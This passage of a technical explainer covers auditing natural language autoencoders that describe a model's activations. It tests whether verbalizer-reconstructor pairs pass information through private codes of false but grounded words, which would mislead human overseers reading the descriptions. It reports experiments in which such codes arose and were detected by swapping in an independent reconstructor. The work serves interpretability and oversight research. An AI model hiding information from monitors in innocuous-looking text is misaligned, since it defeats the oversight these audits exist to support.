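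*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and win a point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together agree on a lever and win every time. Agents from different runs have no reason to have picked the same lever, so they win about one time in ten, which is an accidental agreement rate, *e*, of 0.1. The rate is higher with fewer options. In an example from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), robots learn in self-play to swerve left or right when they meet, and robots from separate runs crash half the time. With *e* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 and no shared code, agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. Agreement about a claim with just two possible values, such as whether a speaker is male or female, would likewise be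 weak evidence unless the auditor tested it on many activations.

Hu and colleagues also tested agents on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour and rank. Agents from one self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, and 2.52 with partners from other runs of the same method. In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card". It was impossible to detect this difference from the agents' scores with their training partners.

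Cross-play can also overstate how well an agent plays with new partners. For a test with people, the researchers chose a published self-play agent that had done well in cross-play. It averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used in training. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, averaged 9.15 with it. Inexperience explains only part of that drop, because the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by another method. The agents with the same design and training method had probably learned many of the same conventions, which people didn't share. In the formula, these agents had a high *s*. An auditor who varied only the random seed of the second reconstructor would run the same risk.

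The better agent was trained with other-play, a method in which each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling of the colours, so conventions that depend on a specific colour stop working. Adding other-play to the first self-play method raised its average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed its self-play score. But it didn't remove every convention. One of the resulting agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are relabelled.

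The identical levers have no names, so separately trained players have nothing to agree on. Hu and colleagues contrast this with two friends who lose each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. The friends may well succeed, because some places stand out to anyone who knows the city. Auditing an NLA is more like the second case. English words had meanings before either reconstructor existed, so an independent reconstructor can be expected to succeed when the verbalizer uses words normally.

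The auditor has to fix the second reconstructor's weights before the test, because a reconstructor that adjusted to the verbalizer during the test could learn the code it was meant to expose. Such adjustment is useful for teamwork, and recent work on cooperation tries to let agents that haven't trained together settle on a convention as they play. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), for example, agents observe what their partner is attending to and converge on a shared choice.

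### Independent witnesses

Agreement from a separately trained reconstructor is stronger evidence for the same reason that agreement between independent witnesses is. Two witnesses who tell the same story are much more convincing if they have never met than if they prepared it together. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) discusses using several methods to "triangulate" on one result, and calls a result robust if it stays the same across methods that are at least partly independent. If *m* independent methods each fail with probability *p*, they all fail with probability *pᵐ*, so three methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in a thousand.

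This calculation doesn't hold if the methods fail together, and Wimsatt warns that good researchers can miss such "illusory robustness" for a long time. His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others. Nearly all the mathematical models of group selection predicted that it would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade re-examined twelve of the models and found five common assumptions that were biologically unrealistic, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of these assumptions, and five models used all five. Both supporters and sceptics of group selection had built these models, so two tests aren't necessarily independent just because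 the people who built them have different outlooks.

In the introduction to a collection of essays on robustness in science, Soler reports the philosopher Tom Nickles's argument that robustness only makes sense relative to a particular kind of failure. A second reconstructor protects against a convention that arose within the audited pair, but not, for instance, against a mistaken association that both reconstructors took from Claude's summaries. Soler also reports Mieke Boon's view that agreement between methods "cannot function as a truth-maker" and can at most show that a result is reliable.

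Philosophers disagree about how to define the independence that matters. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) explains that Bayesian accounts typically appeal to probabilistic independence, then discusses the limits of a newer account by Jonah Schupbach, which treats robustness as a matter of explanation. On Schupbach's account, a second method is valuable when it can separate the favoured explanation of the first result from a specific competitor. Swapping in an independently trained reconstructor fits this description, because a private code would explain a high score from the co-trained reconstructor but not from an independent one.

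However, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found cases in which repeated results from one imperfect instrument support a hypothesis more than the same results from several independent instruments. They developed the analysis in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (2002), which also covers calibration and other ways to get more out of such instruments. In their model, an unreliable instrument gives random answers. A long run of positive answers from one instrument would be a strange coincidence unless the instrument worked, so the run is evidence that the instrument works as well as evidence for the hypothesis. Spreading the same answers over several instruments gives less reason to trust each one.

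That result does not justify trusting the co-trained score, because a co-trained reconstructor that reads a code does not answer at random. It returns the right activation for the wrong word every time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, studies a closer case, in which unreliable sources have a systematic bias and evidence from independent sources regains its advantage. That advantage can disappear again once he allows for degrees of independence, but according to Claveau and Grenier, only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable. Both models are simpler than an auditor's situation. As *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) observes, an unreliable instrument in either model provides no relevant information, whereas a reconstructor might read the topic of a description correctly and misread a name.

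Training more reconstructors can help make up for doubtful independence, but how much it helps depends on how they would come to share a code. Take *a* = 0.9, *e* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.3 again, and suppose that three reconstructors all agree. If each has an independent 30% chance of sharing the code, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 26. If they learned from the same data, so that either all three share the code or none does, the combined ratio is 3.33, only slightly more than the 2.95 from one reconstructor.

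## How is an independent reconstructor trained and used?

An auditor can train an independent reconstructor much as the original reconstructor is trained in the warm start, without reinforcement learning or a second verbalizer.

### The procedure

The auditor first collects activations from the target model at the layer that the audited pair describes, because a reconstructor for any other layer is no use. For example, the pair described in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* works only on the output of block 20. As in the warm start, the activations come from the ends of truncated snippets. Bazzani and Mossing collected 500,000 activations for their warm start, using five positions from each of 100,000 web documents.

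Each activation then needs a description by another author. For real text, a language model usually reads the snippet and writes the description. Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Artificial text allows better descriptions. Dingeto ran part of his audit on stories that a program makes by filling the slots of a template with details such as a name, a place and an object. The program's choices are on record, so a true description of every story is available.

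The auditor then trains the reconstructor by regression, using the NLA's own loss. The descriptions are now fixed, so training can't change their wording to suit this reconstructor. Their accuracy matters because a reconstructor trained on deliberately false descriptions, like the MATS team's, would presumably reconstruct the wrong activations from accurate ones.

The auditor then freezes the weights. Any tuning, such as deciding when to stop training, should use held-out descriptions by the outside author. Choosing the version of the reconstructor that gives the audited descriptions the highest scores would slightly adapt it to those descriptions, which the test is meant to prevent.

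For the test itself, the auditor takes documents that appear in neither training set, collects their activations, and has the audited verbalizer describe each one. Both reconstructors must receive the same stored text, because the verbalizer samples its words and would write something different on a second call. Dingeto scores each reconstructor with the floor-normalised cosine *r* and subtracts:

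evaluator gap = *r*(co-trained) − *r*(independent)

If the co-trained reconstructor scores 0.82 and the independent one scores 0.60, the gap is 0.22. The gap can also be computed in FVE, as in the four-place example. The gap for each description is useful alongside the average, because an average gap of 0.1 could mean a slight loss on every description or a complete failure on a few.

If the audited pair's reconstructor was saved at the end of the warm start, that checkpoint can serve as the second reconstructor for a quick preliminary check. It technically qualifies as independent because it has processed none of the verbalizer's output. However, the verbalizer's earliest rewards came from a nearly identical network, so the verbalizer has had some chance to adapt to it. The checkpoint also learned from the same summaries as the co-trained reconstructor. A high score from it should therefore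 count for less than one from a separately trained reconstructor.

### What should differ

Training a second reconstructor separately removes only the conventions that it cannot learn from its own training. The auditor's changes determine which conventions those are.

| What the auditor changes | Shared convention that this removes |
|---|---|
| Random seed | An arbitrary choice that one training run happened to settle on, like one lever among ten identical ones |
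| Documents | An association that holds only in one collection, such as "harbour" meaning trade because every harbour story in it is about trade |
| Author of the descriptions | The author's habits, such as inventing a fishing village whenever a text is about crafts |
| Phrasing | Signals in the sentence frames, the headings or the order of the claims |
| Base model | Odd associations between words that both reconstructors inherited from the same pretrained network |

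Using a new seed requires nothing extra, but the Hanabi results suggest that it removes the least. Changing the phrasing also requires fairly little. Dingeto trained one independent reconstructor on a separate family of paraphrases with different sentence frames and a different slot order, so only the slot words were the same. Changing the base model is possible because a reconstructor doesn't have to be a copy of the target model. Dingeto's target models had activations with 256 coordinates, while the verbalizers and reconstructors were built on a language model with half a billion parameters, plus a small adapter to convert between the two sizes of vector.

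Each change also adds ways for the second reconstructor to fail that have nothing to do with a shared code. A different base model may be worse at the task, and a reconstructor trained on only one style of description may do badly with another. In the earlier formula, a change that lowers *s*, the chance of a shared code, may also lower *a*, the chance of agreement when the words have their ordinary meaning. The auditor therefore needs controls that show whether a failure comes from a code or from a weak reconstructor.

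### Testing one claim at a time

The evaluator gap applies to whole descriptions and doesn't show which words cause it. For that, the auditor tests whether each claim is grounded. If *z*′ is the description *z* with only the claim *c* replaced by a false alternative, the drop in score is

Δ*r*(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z*′)

and it has to exceed a threshold τ.

In one of Dingeto's examples, the story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The verbalizer described Mia at a market carrying a mirror, and the co-trained reconstructor still reached *r* = 0.94. Replacing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and replacing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11. Replacing "Mia", the one correct word of the three, lowered it by only 0.01. With τ = 0.05, the two false words therefore count as grounded, but "Mia" does not.

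The auditor then repeats the measurement with the independent reconstructor. If the drops for "market" and "mirror" disappear, the pair was using those words in a private code. If the drops remain, the words are misleading about the story but still help both reconstructors. That can happen when a false claim conveys the gist, like the invented rehabilitation book, or when both reconstructors have learned the same mistake.

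True claims also need to be tested with both reconstructors. The auditor hopes to find true claims that are grounded for both, because the words are then accurate and also carry information to a network that never trained with the verbalizer. If a true claim is grounded only for the co-trained reconstructor, the independent one may be unable to use claims of that kind, or the verbalizer and co-trained reconstructor may have attached a second meaning to the sentence, as the picture-describing networks did with "Mike has a hat". A claim that is grounded for neither reconstructor is padding, even if it is true.

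A claim that is already false has to be replaced with a different false claim. Replacing "market" with "forest" would correct the description, which should help the independent reconstructor and hurt one that relies on a code, as in the four-place example. An auditor who knows the truth can use such corrections as an extra test, but mixing them with false replacements would make the measurement harder to interpret.

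The threshold has to exceed the changes in score that occur by chance. On the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto estimated this noise from edits that carried no grounding signal, and 95% of them changed *r* by 0.017 or less. He reports results at thresholds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, all above that level.

### Edits that change too much

The test also depends on each edit changing only one claim. A language model usually makes the edits, and it may also rewrite the surrounding text. If it is asked to change the place in "Mia at the market carrying a mirror", it might return "Tom at the harbour carrying a lamp". The whole drop would then count towards the place, even though the person and the object also changed.

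Dingeto checked two editing models on the released NLA. A proprietary model made valid edits 68.4% of the time, and the open model Gemma-4-12B did so 99.3% of the time. Most of the invalid edits were too large, and they inflated apparent grounding roughly sevenfold, so an audit with the proprietary model would have greatly overstated how well supported the descriptions were. Dingeto used the open model for his reported grounding results and filtered out its remaining invalid edits. He also withdrew some figures from an earlier experiment after finding that oversized edits had contaminated about a third of its labels.

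Oversized edits are especially harmful in a swap. They damage parts of the description that the independent reconstructor uses, so its score falls even if it doesn't use the claim under test. A false word that only the co-trained reconstructor uses will then seem to affect both scores, and the private code will go unnoticed.

The auditor can avoid the editing model by covering the claim's words with a neutral filler and scoring the text again. Dingeto found that this agreed almost perfectly with the validated replacement test, with an AUC of 0.997. AUC measures how well a score separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

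Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead deleted claims and measured the rise in squared error. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims. Because they used the co-trained reconstructor, their test also can't distinguish a false claim that conveys the gist from one that belongs to a code. Running the same deletions through an independent reconstructor would help distinguish the two.

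### Reading the two scores together

Each of the two reconstructors can give a whole description a high or low score, so there are four possible outcomes. A score should count as high if it is close to what the same reconstructor achieves on descriptions known to be good, rather than if it passes a fixed threshold, because the weaker reconstructor scores lower even on good descriptions.

| Co-trained | Independent | What the auditor can conclude |
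|---|---|---|
| High | High | The words carry much of the activation's content in a way that both reconstructors can use. A code private to the audited pair is an unlikely explanation of the score. Individual claims may still be false. |
| High | Low | Either the pair uses a private code or the independent reconstructor can't cope with these descriptions. Controls have to decide between the two. |
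| Low | High | The words do carry the content, and the co-trained reconstructor is at fault. It may have trained too briefly or belong to an older version of the target model. |
| Low | Low | Neither reconstructor recovers much. The descriptions may leave out most of the content, or the activations may be unlike those used in training. This is no evidence for or against a code. |

Two high scores can simply mean that the descriptions quote the text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA twelve neighbouring activations, it copied runs averaging 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for their ordinary NLA. Any competent reconstructor could score well on such quotations, so the descriptions should beat a baseline of just the text's last few words.

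### Is the second reconstructor just worse?

A low independent score could be due to a poor reconstructor, or to one that wasn't trained on this style of writing. Style is a serious concern. When Dingeto replaced the description with the target model's raw input text, the released reconstructor's *r* fell from 0.84 to 0.27, even though that text completely determines the activation.

Dingeto attributes only part of this fall to the reconstructor's specialisation in description-like text. Bazzani and Mossing's baseline suggests that specialisation may explain more of the fall than he allows, since a reconstructor trained on raw text did well when given only twelve tokens of it. The target models differ, so the comparison is imperfect. But it seems that a reconstructor can do very badly with highly informative text merely because it wasn't trained on that kind of text.

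The most direct control is to score the independent reconstructor on descriptions known to be true. For artificial stories, the auditor can write these from the record. For real text, the nearest substitute is a set of held-out descriptions by the outside author, which are at best accurate about the text and may not match the activation. Suppose the reconstructor scores 0.70 on the known-true descriptions and 0.45 on the audited ones. It can evidently rebuild activations from words, so general weakness can't explain the lower score. If it instead scores 0.47 on the known-true descriptions, the 0.45 is almost no evidence about the verbalizer.

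A competent independent reconstructor may still score poorly because it is not used to the verbalizer's style. To check this, the auditor can have a language model rewrite the descriptions in the style the reconstructor was trained on, with instructions to keep every claim. The rewriting will preserve a private code made of false claims, so if the score stays low, style is probably not the reason. Paraphrasing can itself lower the score, however. In Dingeto's test, it lowered the released reconstructor's *r* from 0.84 to 0.75. The instruction to keep every claim is important because when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had descriptions rewritten for coherence, the rewriting removed contradictory claims and FVE fell substantially.

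Mismatched activations, which already supply the floor in *r*, provide another control. If matched pairs score no higher than the floor, the reconstructor returns much the same vector for any input. The released NLA passes this check easily, with a floor of almost exactly zero.

The mismatched pairs need to be chosen carefully. In a related control for probes, Dingeto at first paired each row of his data with the next one and got 0.163, well above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from the same document and contained the same facts. Pairing each row with one half the dataset away brought the result back to chance.

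This control can't rule out a code, though, because a pair that uses a code also tells activations apart. Denamganaï cites a test by Chalnev in which descriptions matched the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly to confirm that the round trip worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

The third control uses the claim-level test. A reconstructor that is just worse should respond less to true and false claims alike. If true claims stay grounded after the swap and only false ones lose their effect, weakness is a poor explanation for the loss. Dingeto relies mainly on this argument, and in his artificial stories the true claims did stay grounded, even for the reconstructor that had learned from different phrasing. The comparison is fairest between claims of the same kind, such as true and false place names, because a reconstructor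 might be good at names and bad at places. If the verbalizer's errors were mostly about places, that weakness would look like a code.

### When the target model changes

A reconstructor learns to predict the activations of one version of the target model. Further training of the target model can change those activations, and the reconstructor may then become inaccurate.

Dingeto measured this with probes fitted to an earlier state of his small target models. As the models continued training, the probes' performance fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps. An affine map from the new activations to the old ones, fitted on about 7,000 pairs, restored the probes in all nine cases he tried, so the information was still there. Each pair consisted of the two versions' activations for the same input, so the repair needed no labels. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

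Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested the same kind of repair and, according to Dingeto, found the same drift on models with two and seven billion parameters. Duan ranks the possible repairs from least to most effort, starting with doing nothing, then fitting a map without labels, and ending with full retraining, and picks the first that recovers at least half of the lost accuracy or brings AUC above 0.70. As a control, Duan fits maps on shuffled pairs. An auditor who tries this repair should do the same, because a map fitted to mismatched activations should fail.

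NLAs seem to be less affected by light fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a target model, but say they did not study it carefully. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully. They applied each of the released NLAs for four open models, unchanged, to twenty lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model, all of which had learned to conceal a secret word. They also measured the activation shift, which is the squared distance between the old and new activations divided by the variance of the original model's activations. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved an activation by about the typical distance between activations from unrelated prompts.

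| Target model | Median shift, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Only the Llama NLA lost much. A heavier change made the original NLA unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. Measuring the shift takes little compute and gives some warning of a loss, but Gemma-3-27B also shifted a good deal and its NLA lost little.

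These results fit with Dingeto's if the amount of training is what matters, since a model still learning its basic task presumably changes more than a finished one that learns to keep a secret. They don't show that the swap itself is safe to reuse, because every FVE in the table comes from a co-trained reconstructor. An independent one may or may not have done as well.

It is safest to use the same version of the target model for both reconstructors. If the co-trained reconstructor was trained on an old version and the auditor trains the independent one on the new version, only the co-trained score drops. The evaluator gap then shrinks, and the auditor may miss a real code. If the independent reconstructor is the old one, the gap widens, which can look like a code. If retraining takes too much compute, the auditor can apply an affine map to the new activations before giving them to the verbalizer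 and comparing them with either reconstruction. This should work for reconstructors as it does for probes, but most of the evidence so far is about probes.

### What it costs

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute, mainly because of the reinforcement learning. For Gemma-3-27B, training took 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. Even Bazzani and Mossing's much smaller run generated just over a million descriptions.

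The warm-start data would be enough to train an independent reconstructor. Training would use regression to fit one shortened network to 500,000 descriptions, without generating any text. A smaller dataset may also work, judging by the MATS team's runs.

Generating the descriptions may be the largest expense, since a capable language model has to write hundreds of thousands of them. But they depend only on the documents, not the target model, so an auditor can generate them once and reuse them for every new model or version, collecting fresh activations and repeating the regression each time.

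Scoring takes little compute by comparison. The swap adds one pass through the independent reconstructor for each description. The claim-level test takes more, because a description with ten claims needs ten edits, and then the original and the ten edited versions must each be scored, which takes 22 passes with two reconstructors. Masking the claims makes the edits unnecessary.

An auditor with no training budget could borrow the reconstructor from another team's NLA for the same target model and layer, a form of cross-play between NLAs. The borrowed reconstructor will have adapted to its own verbalizer, perhaps including a code the two share, so a low score would be hard to interpret. A high score would still be informative, as long as the two NLAs did not start from the same warm-start descriptions.

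## What did the check find when the true content was known?

In a July 2026 preprint, Dingeto applies both parts of the check, the swap and the claim-level test, to activations whose possible content is known. He knows it because he himself built the texts, the target models that read them, and the NLAs that describe the target models' activations.

### Two template worlds

Each text fills five slots in a fixed template. In the story world, a program picks a name (from 20 options), a place (12), an object (12), an activity (8) and an ending (8), and adds random filler sentences. The slots in the marketplace world are a customer (20 options), a shop (10), an item (14), a payment (6) and an outcome (10). The marketplace world uses two templates and varies the amount of filler, to test whether the results depend on the exact layout of the stories.

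The target models are eight-layer transformers that Dingeto trained from scratch on 120,000 stories. The verbalizer receives the activation from layer 4 at one marked position partway through the story. The models process text from left to right, so that activation can depend only on earlier words, and where a slot appears in the story limits what the activation can hold about it.

| Slots in the story world | Where they appear | What the activation can hold |
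|---|---|---|
| Name | Before the marked position and again after it | Retained, because the target model will need the name again |
| Place, object | Only before it | Faded, because the target model has no further use for them |
| Activity, ending | Only after it | Nothing, because the target model has not read them yet |

In the marketplace world, the customer, shop and item come before the marked position and the payment and outcome come after it.

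The NLA's warm start used true descriptions of whole stories, including the activity and the ending. Training then alternated between fitting the reconstructor and rejection sampling, a simpler method related to GRPO in which the verbalizer learns from those of its own descriptions that give the best reconstructions. Because the warm-start descriptions were true, the verbalizer can't have learned any false convention from them. But they also taught it to name an activity and an ending that it had no way of knowing.

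The audit is exact because the vocabularies are closed. A program finds claims by searching for the listed words, then checks each claim against the record, so no language model has to judge them. To test grounding, the program replaces one word with another from the same slot, so the edit is never too large.

### Mia at the market

The example about Mia, the forest and the compass comes from the story world. In the story, Mia later juggles and finds a bead, but in the description she is at a market with a mirror, then paints, and finally finds a shell.

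| Slot | In the story | In the description | Drop in *r* when the word is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Four of the five claims are false, yet the co-trained reconstructor scores *r* = 0.94, above the average of 0.71–0.86 in these runs. It relies on three of the false words and hardly uses the true one. The largest drop is for "paint", which describes something that had not yet appeared in the target model's input.

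These drops come from the co-trained reconstructor alone, so they only make the three words candidates for a private code.

### The results of the swap

Dingeto ran the standard recipe with three seeds in the story world and two in the marketplace world. Private codes appeared in all five runs. He detected them from differences of 0.30–0.80 between the share of claims that were grounded and the share that were true.

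Such a difference sets a minimum on how much false wording the reconstructor uses. Every grounded claim is either true or false, so

share grounded ≤ share true + share both grounded and false

A difference of 0.30 therefore means that at least 30% of the claims were both grounded and false. The real share is higher if some true claims are ungrounded, as "Mia" was.

The independent reconstructor mostly did not use this wording. In the slots that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The share that remained does not necessarily mean that the reconstructor had learned part of the code. Claims about partially readable slots were true 15–26% of the time, and an independent reconstructor should respond to those. It may also do slightly worse with one wrong place than with another by chance.

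The evaluator gap was 0.17–0.38 and the co-trained scores were 0.71–0.86, so the independent scores must have been between 0.33 and 0.69. The descriptions therefore still conveyed a fair amount to a reconstructor that hadn't learned the code.

True claims stayed grounded under the independent reconstructor, which is Dingeto's main evidence that it was not just weaker. But the only figure he reports for this is 1.00, from contrast runs in which the target model had special training. Figures for true claims in the standard runs would have made his case easier to assess.

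The reconstructor trained on different phrasing gave the same pattern to within about 0.05 across three seeds, so the result doesn't depend on the independent reconstructor having learned the pair's sentence template.

The verbalizer also made false claims when the correct value was available in the activations. For some marketplace slots, probes could recover the value 55–72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated it correctly only 15–26% of the time. For the slot that probes could read completely, 44–96% of the verbalizer's claims were true, depending on the seed, while 76–88% were grounded across all runs. By the inequality above, at least 32% of the claims in the worst run were grounded but false.

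### Codes in slots not yet read

One of the marketplace codes used a slot that comes after the marked position, just as "paint" comes after it in the story about Mia. These cases are the clearest evidence that the pair uses words for something other than their meaning.

The verbalizer may put a false word in a faded slot because the activation holds only a weak trace of the true one. For example, it may name a different place with a similar activation. This can't explain false claims about the activity, because the activation holds no trace of it. In one standard run in the story world, 102 of the verbalizer's 800 claims about activities and endings were true. That is 12.75%, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight words.

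If replacing "paint" still lowers the score, the reconstructor must be using the word to infer something else that the activation does hold. For example, the verbalizer might write "paint" whenever the place is a forest, so the reconstructor could recover the forest even from a description that puts Mia at a market. The activity and the ending have 8 × 8 = 64 possible combinations, or six bits, and a verbalizer without such a code would have to pick one at random. Reconstruction improves if the verbalizer uses those six bits to convey the place, the object or even the filler sentences.

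Sometimes Mia will go on to paint, which makes the claim true by luck. A check for truth alone would then pass the description, even though the reconstructor would still be using the claim as a sign for the forest.

The swap should work especially well on such slots. In true descriptions of these stories, the activity varies independently of everything the activation contains, so a reconstructor trained on them does best by ignoring it. Natural text rarely allows such a clear test. Language models predict upcoming text, so an activation may well contain a prediction of later words, and a description of that prediction could be faithful.

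### Training the target model to stay readable

Dingeto's contrast runs use his method RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), which changes the target model instead of the NLA. He had first tried to train target models so that their activations moved closer to their own reconstructions. This removed slot content at every strength he tested, and even freshly trained probes couldn't find it. Reconstructions leave out some information, so moving activations closer to them removes that information from the activations too. Relying on a fixed probe also failed, because of the drift in activations described earlier.

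RECAP adds small linear classifiers, called heads, which read the activation while the target model trains. In the template worlds, each head predicts the value of one chosen slot. The training loss becomes

loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × head loss

with *w* = 0.3 in these runs. The head loss adjusts the target model's weights as well as the heads, so the target model learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear classifier can read. The correct answers come from the record of the story, so the target model can't lower this loss by discarding the content.

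A head trained with a model may adapt to that model's peculiarities, much as a co-trained reconstructor does, so Dingeto measured readability only with fresh probes. In all five runs, the probes recovered the chosen content perfectly, and the target model's average prediction error rose by only 0.001 nats, a unit of surprise based on natural logarithms. The heads learned nothing about slots the target model had not yet read.

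He then trained new NLAs on these target models in the usual way. Their claims about the chosen slots were almost always true, and almost always grounded with both the co-trained and the independent reconstructor. False claims about the remaining slots had a grounding of about zero. No codes appeared, and the evaluator gap was about 0.003.

For the story about Mia, the new description correctly names Mia, the forest and the compass, and scores 0.99. Replacing any of the three lowers the score by 0.32 or 0.33. The description also includes the right activity, juggling, and a wrong ending, an acorn, but replacing either does not change the score. A random guess among the eight possible activities would be right one time in eight.

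The contrast shows that a co-trained reconstructor doesn't automatically outscore an independent one. If RECAP made no difference and five of the ten runs would have developed codes anyway, the chance of those being exactly the five standard runs is 1 in 252. But RECAP also changes the activations, which may make them easier for any reconstructor to rebuild. The near-zero gap therefore doesn't prove that the independent reconstructor was equally competent on the standard target models. Scoring that reconstructor on true descriptions of those models' activations would have tested this directly, but Dingeto reports no such score.

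It is also unclear why the codes disappear. Dingeto points out that a head reads the activation directly, with no text in which to hide a code. That explains why the heads can't develop codes, but not why codes disappear from the NLA, which still communicates through text. Perhaps true words already rebuild a RECAP activation so well after the warm start that a code would add little.

Some further runs complicate this explanation. When Dingeto applied RECAP to only some of the slots, he expected codes to move into the others, but none appeared at any of the three levels he tried. These runs used one seed in one world. He didn't isolate a cause, but probes found less of the unprotected content than before (0.10–0.15 instead of 0.21–0.27), so there may have been less for a code to convey.

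### Weaknesses of the design

Codes arose in all five runs, but five is a small sample. If codes arose in only 55% of such runs, all five would show them about one time in twenty. The same author built the worlds, the models and the test, so an undetected flaw in the shared software could affect every run. The replication in the marketplace world makes it less likely that the result is an accident of the story template, but it doesn't rule out a software flaw.

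The templates may make codes more common than they would be in practice. The verbalizer learned to fill every slot, even when it had no information, and it could swap one listed word for another without making the sentence less fluent. A verbalizer that writes freely could leave out what it doesn't know. Dingeto also lists no Kullback–Leibler penalty among his training steps. At the weight used in the NLA replication on Qwen3-8B, that penalty would do little to prevent a single wrong word, but it might slow the spread of a convention across a whole description.

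Other differences could make codes more likely in large NLAs. An ordinary description runs to 100 words or more, so it has many more places for a code than a sentence with five slots. Real activations also contain far more that might be hard for a verbalizer to put into plain words. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how common codes are in large NLAs. It does show that a pair can develop them after a truthful warm start, without an adversary or any reward for secrecy, and that the swap can detect them.

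### Pythia-160M

Dingeto also tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. He continued its training on 500 million tokens, with heads that predicted which of 64 common content words had appeared recently. The increase in prediction error was 0.010 nats, too small to distinguish from zero with three seeds.

The design of the heads mattered. With 512 words, a simple version achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent", since most of the words are absent most of the time. Fresh probes showed that it had not made anything more readable. Giving the rare positive cases more weight fixed this, but for 512 words the prediction error rose by 0.14–0.20 nats.

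He then trained an NLA for the RECAP model and another for a control model that had received the same further training but without heads. The NLAs' descriptions followed a template that listed content words from the text. A word counted as true if it occurred in the last 64 tokens, so descriptions of ordinary text could also be checked exactly. Each audit covered 400 activations.

| | Control | RECAP |
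|---|---|---|
| Words stated | 406 | 252 |
| True | 6% | 44% |
| Grounded at τ = 0.02 | 48% | 78% |
| Grounded at τ = 0.05 | 29% | 65% |
| Grounded at τ = 0.10 | 15% | 47% |
| Average *r* | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The gain in truth seems reliable. Across three seeds, the RECAP figure stayed at 44–46% and the control's never exceeded about 6%. A stronger verbalizer and reconstructor raised the figures to 57% for RECAP and 15% for the control. But the verbalizer still conveyed less than the activation contained. When a probe identified the same share of the words present as the verbalizer, about 80% of the probe's answers were correct, compared with 44–63% of the verbalizer's. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth eliminated that difference.

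The evidence for codes is much weaker here, because the gap between the shares of grounded and true words depends heavily on the threshold. At the lowest threshold, Dingeto finds a gap of 0.42 for the control and 0.33 for RECAP. He reads the control's gap as the same pattern of grounded but false wording he saw in the template worlds. At τ = 0.05, the threshold he applied to the story about Mia, the gap is 0.23 for the control and 0.21 for RECAP, so RECAP barely reduces it. At τ = 0.10, the gaps are 0.09 and 0.03.

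The audit measured this grounding only with the co-trained reconstructor, so it doesn't repeat the swap. Related words tend to occur together in ordinary text, so a verbalizer might list "court" for a passage about a trial even if the word never appears there. The claim would be false under the 64-token rule, but it would help any reconstructor that had learned to associate courts with trials. Without an independent reconstructor, the audit can't distinguish useful false claims like this one from a private code that only the co-trained reconstructor can decode.

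When Dingeto continued training without the heads, most of the readability that RECAP had added disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved most of it. A developer who used RECAP early in training and then fine-tuned the model without the head loss would probably lose most of the benefit before release.

### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the template-world experiment, whether by the same method or with larger models. Dingeto didn't report a swap for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, though he audited its claims in other ways.

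Denamganaï looked for private conventions in that NLA in October 2026. He had an outside model reword the descriptions of 60 conversations without changing their claims, then measured how far the reconstruction moved. The median rewrite moved it by 2.1% of the distance between the original reconstruction and one made from another conversation's description. Shuffling the original words moved it by 15.2%. About one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and a reader couldn't have predicted which ones.

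Denamganaï concludes from the small median that private conventions don't explain why the NLA barely distinguishes true claims from false ones. His test makes a code based on synonym choice unlikely, but the codes in the template worlds consisted of false claims, which survive this kind of rewriting. All the scoring also used the co-trained reconstructor, so the test doesn't replace swapping in an independently trained one.

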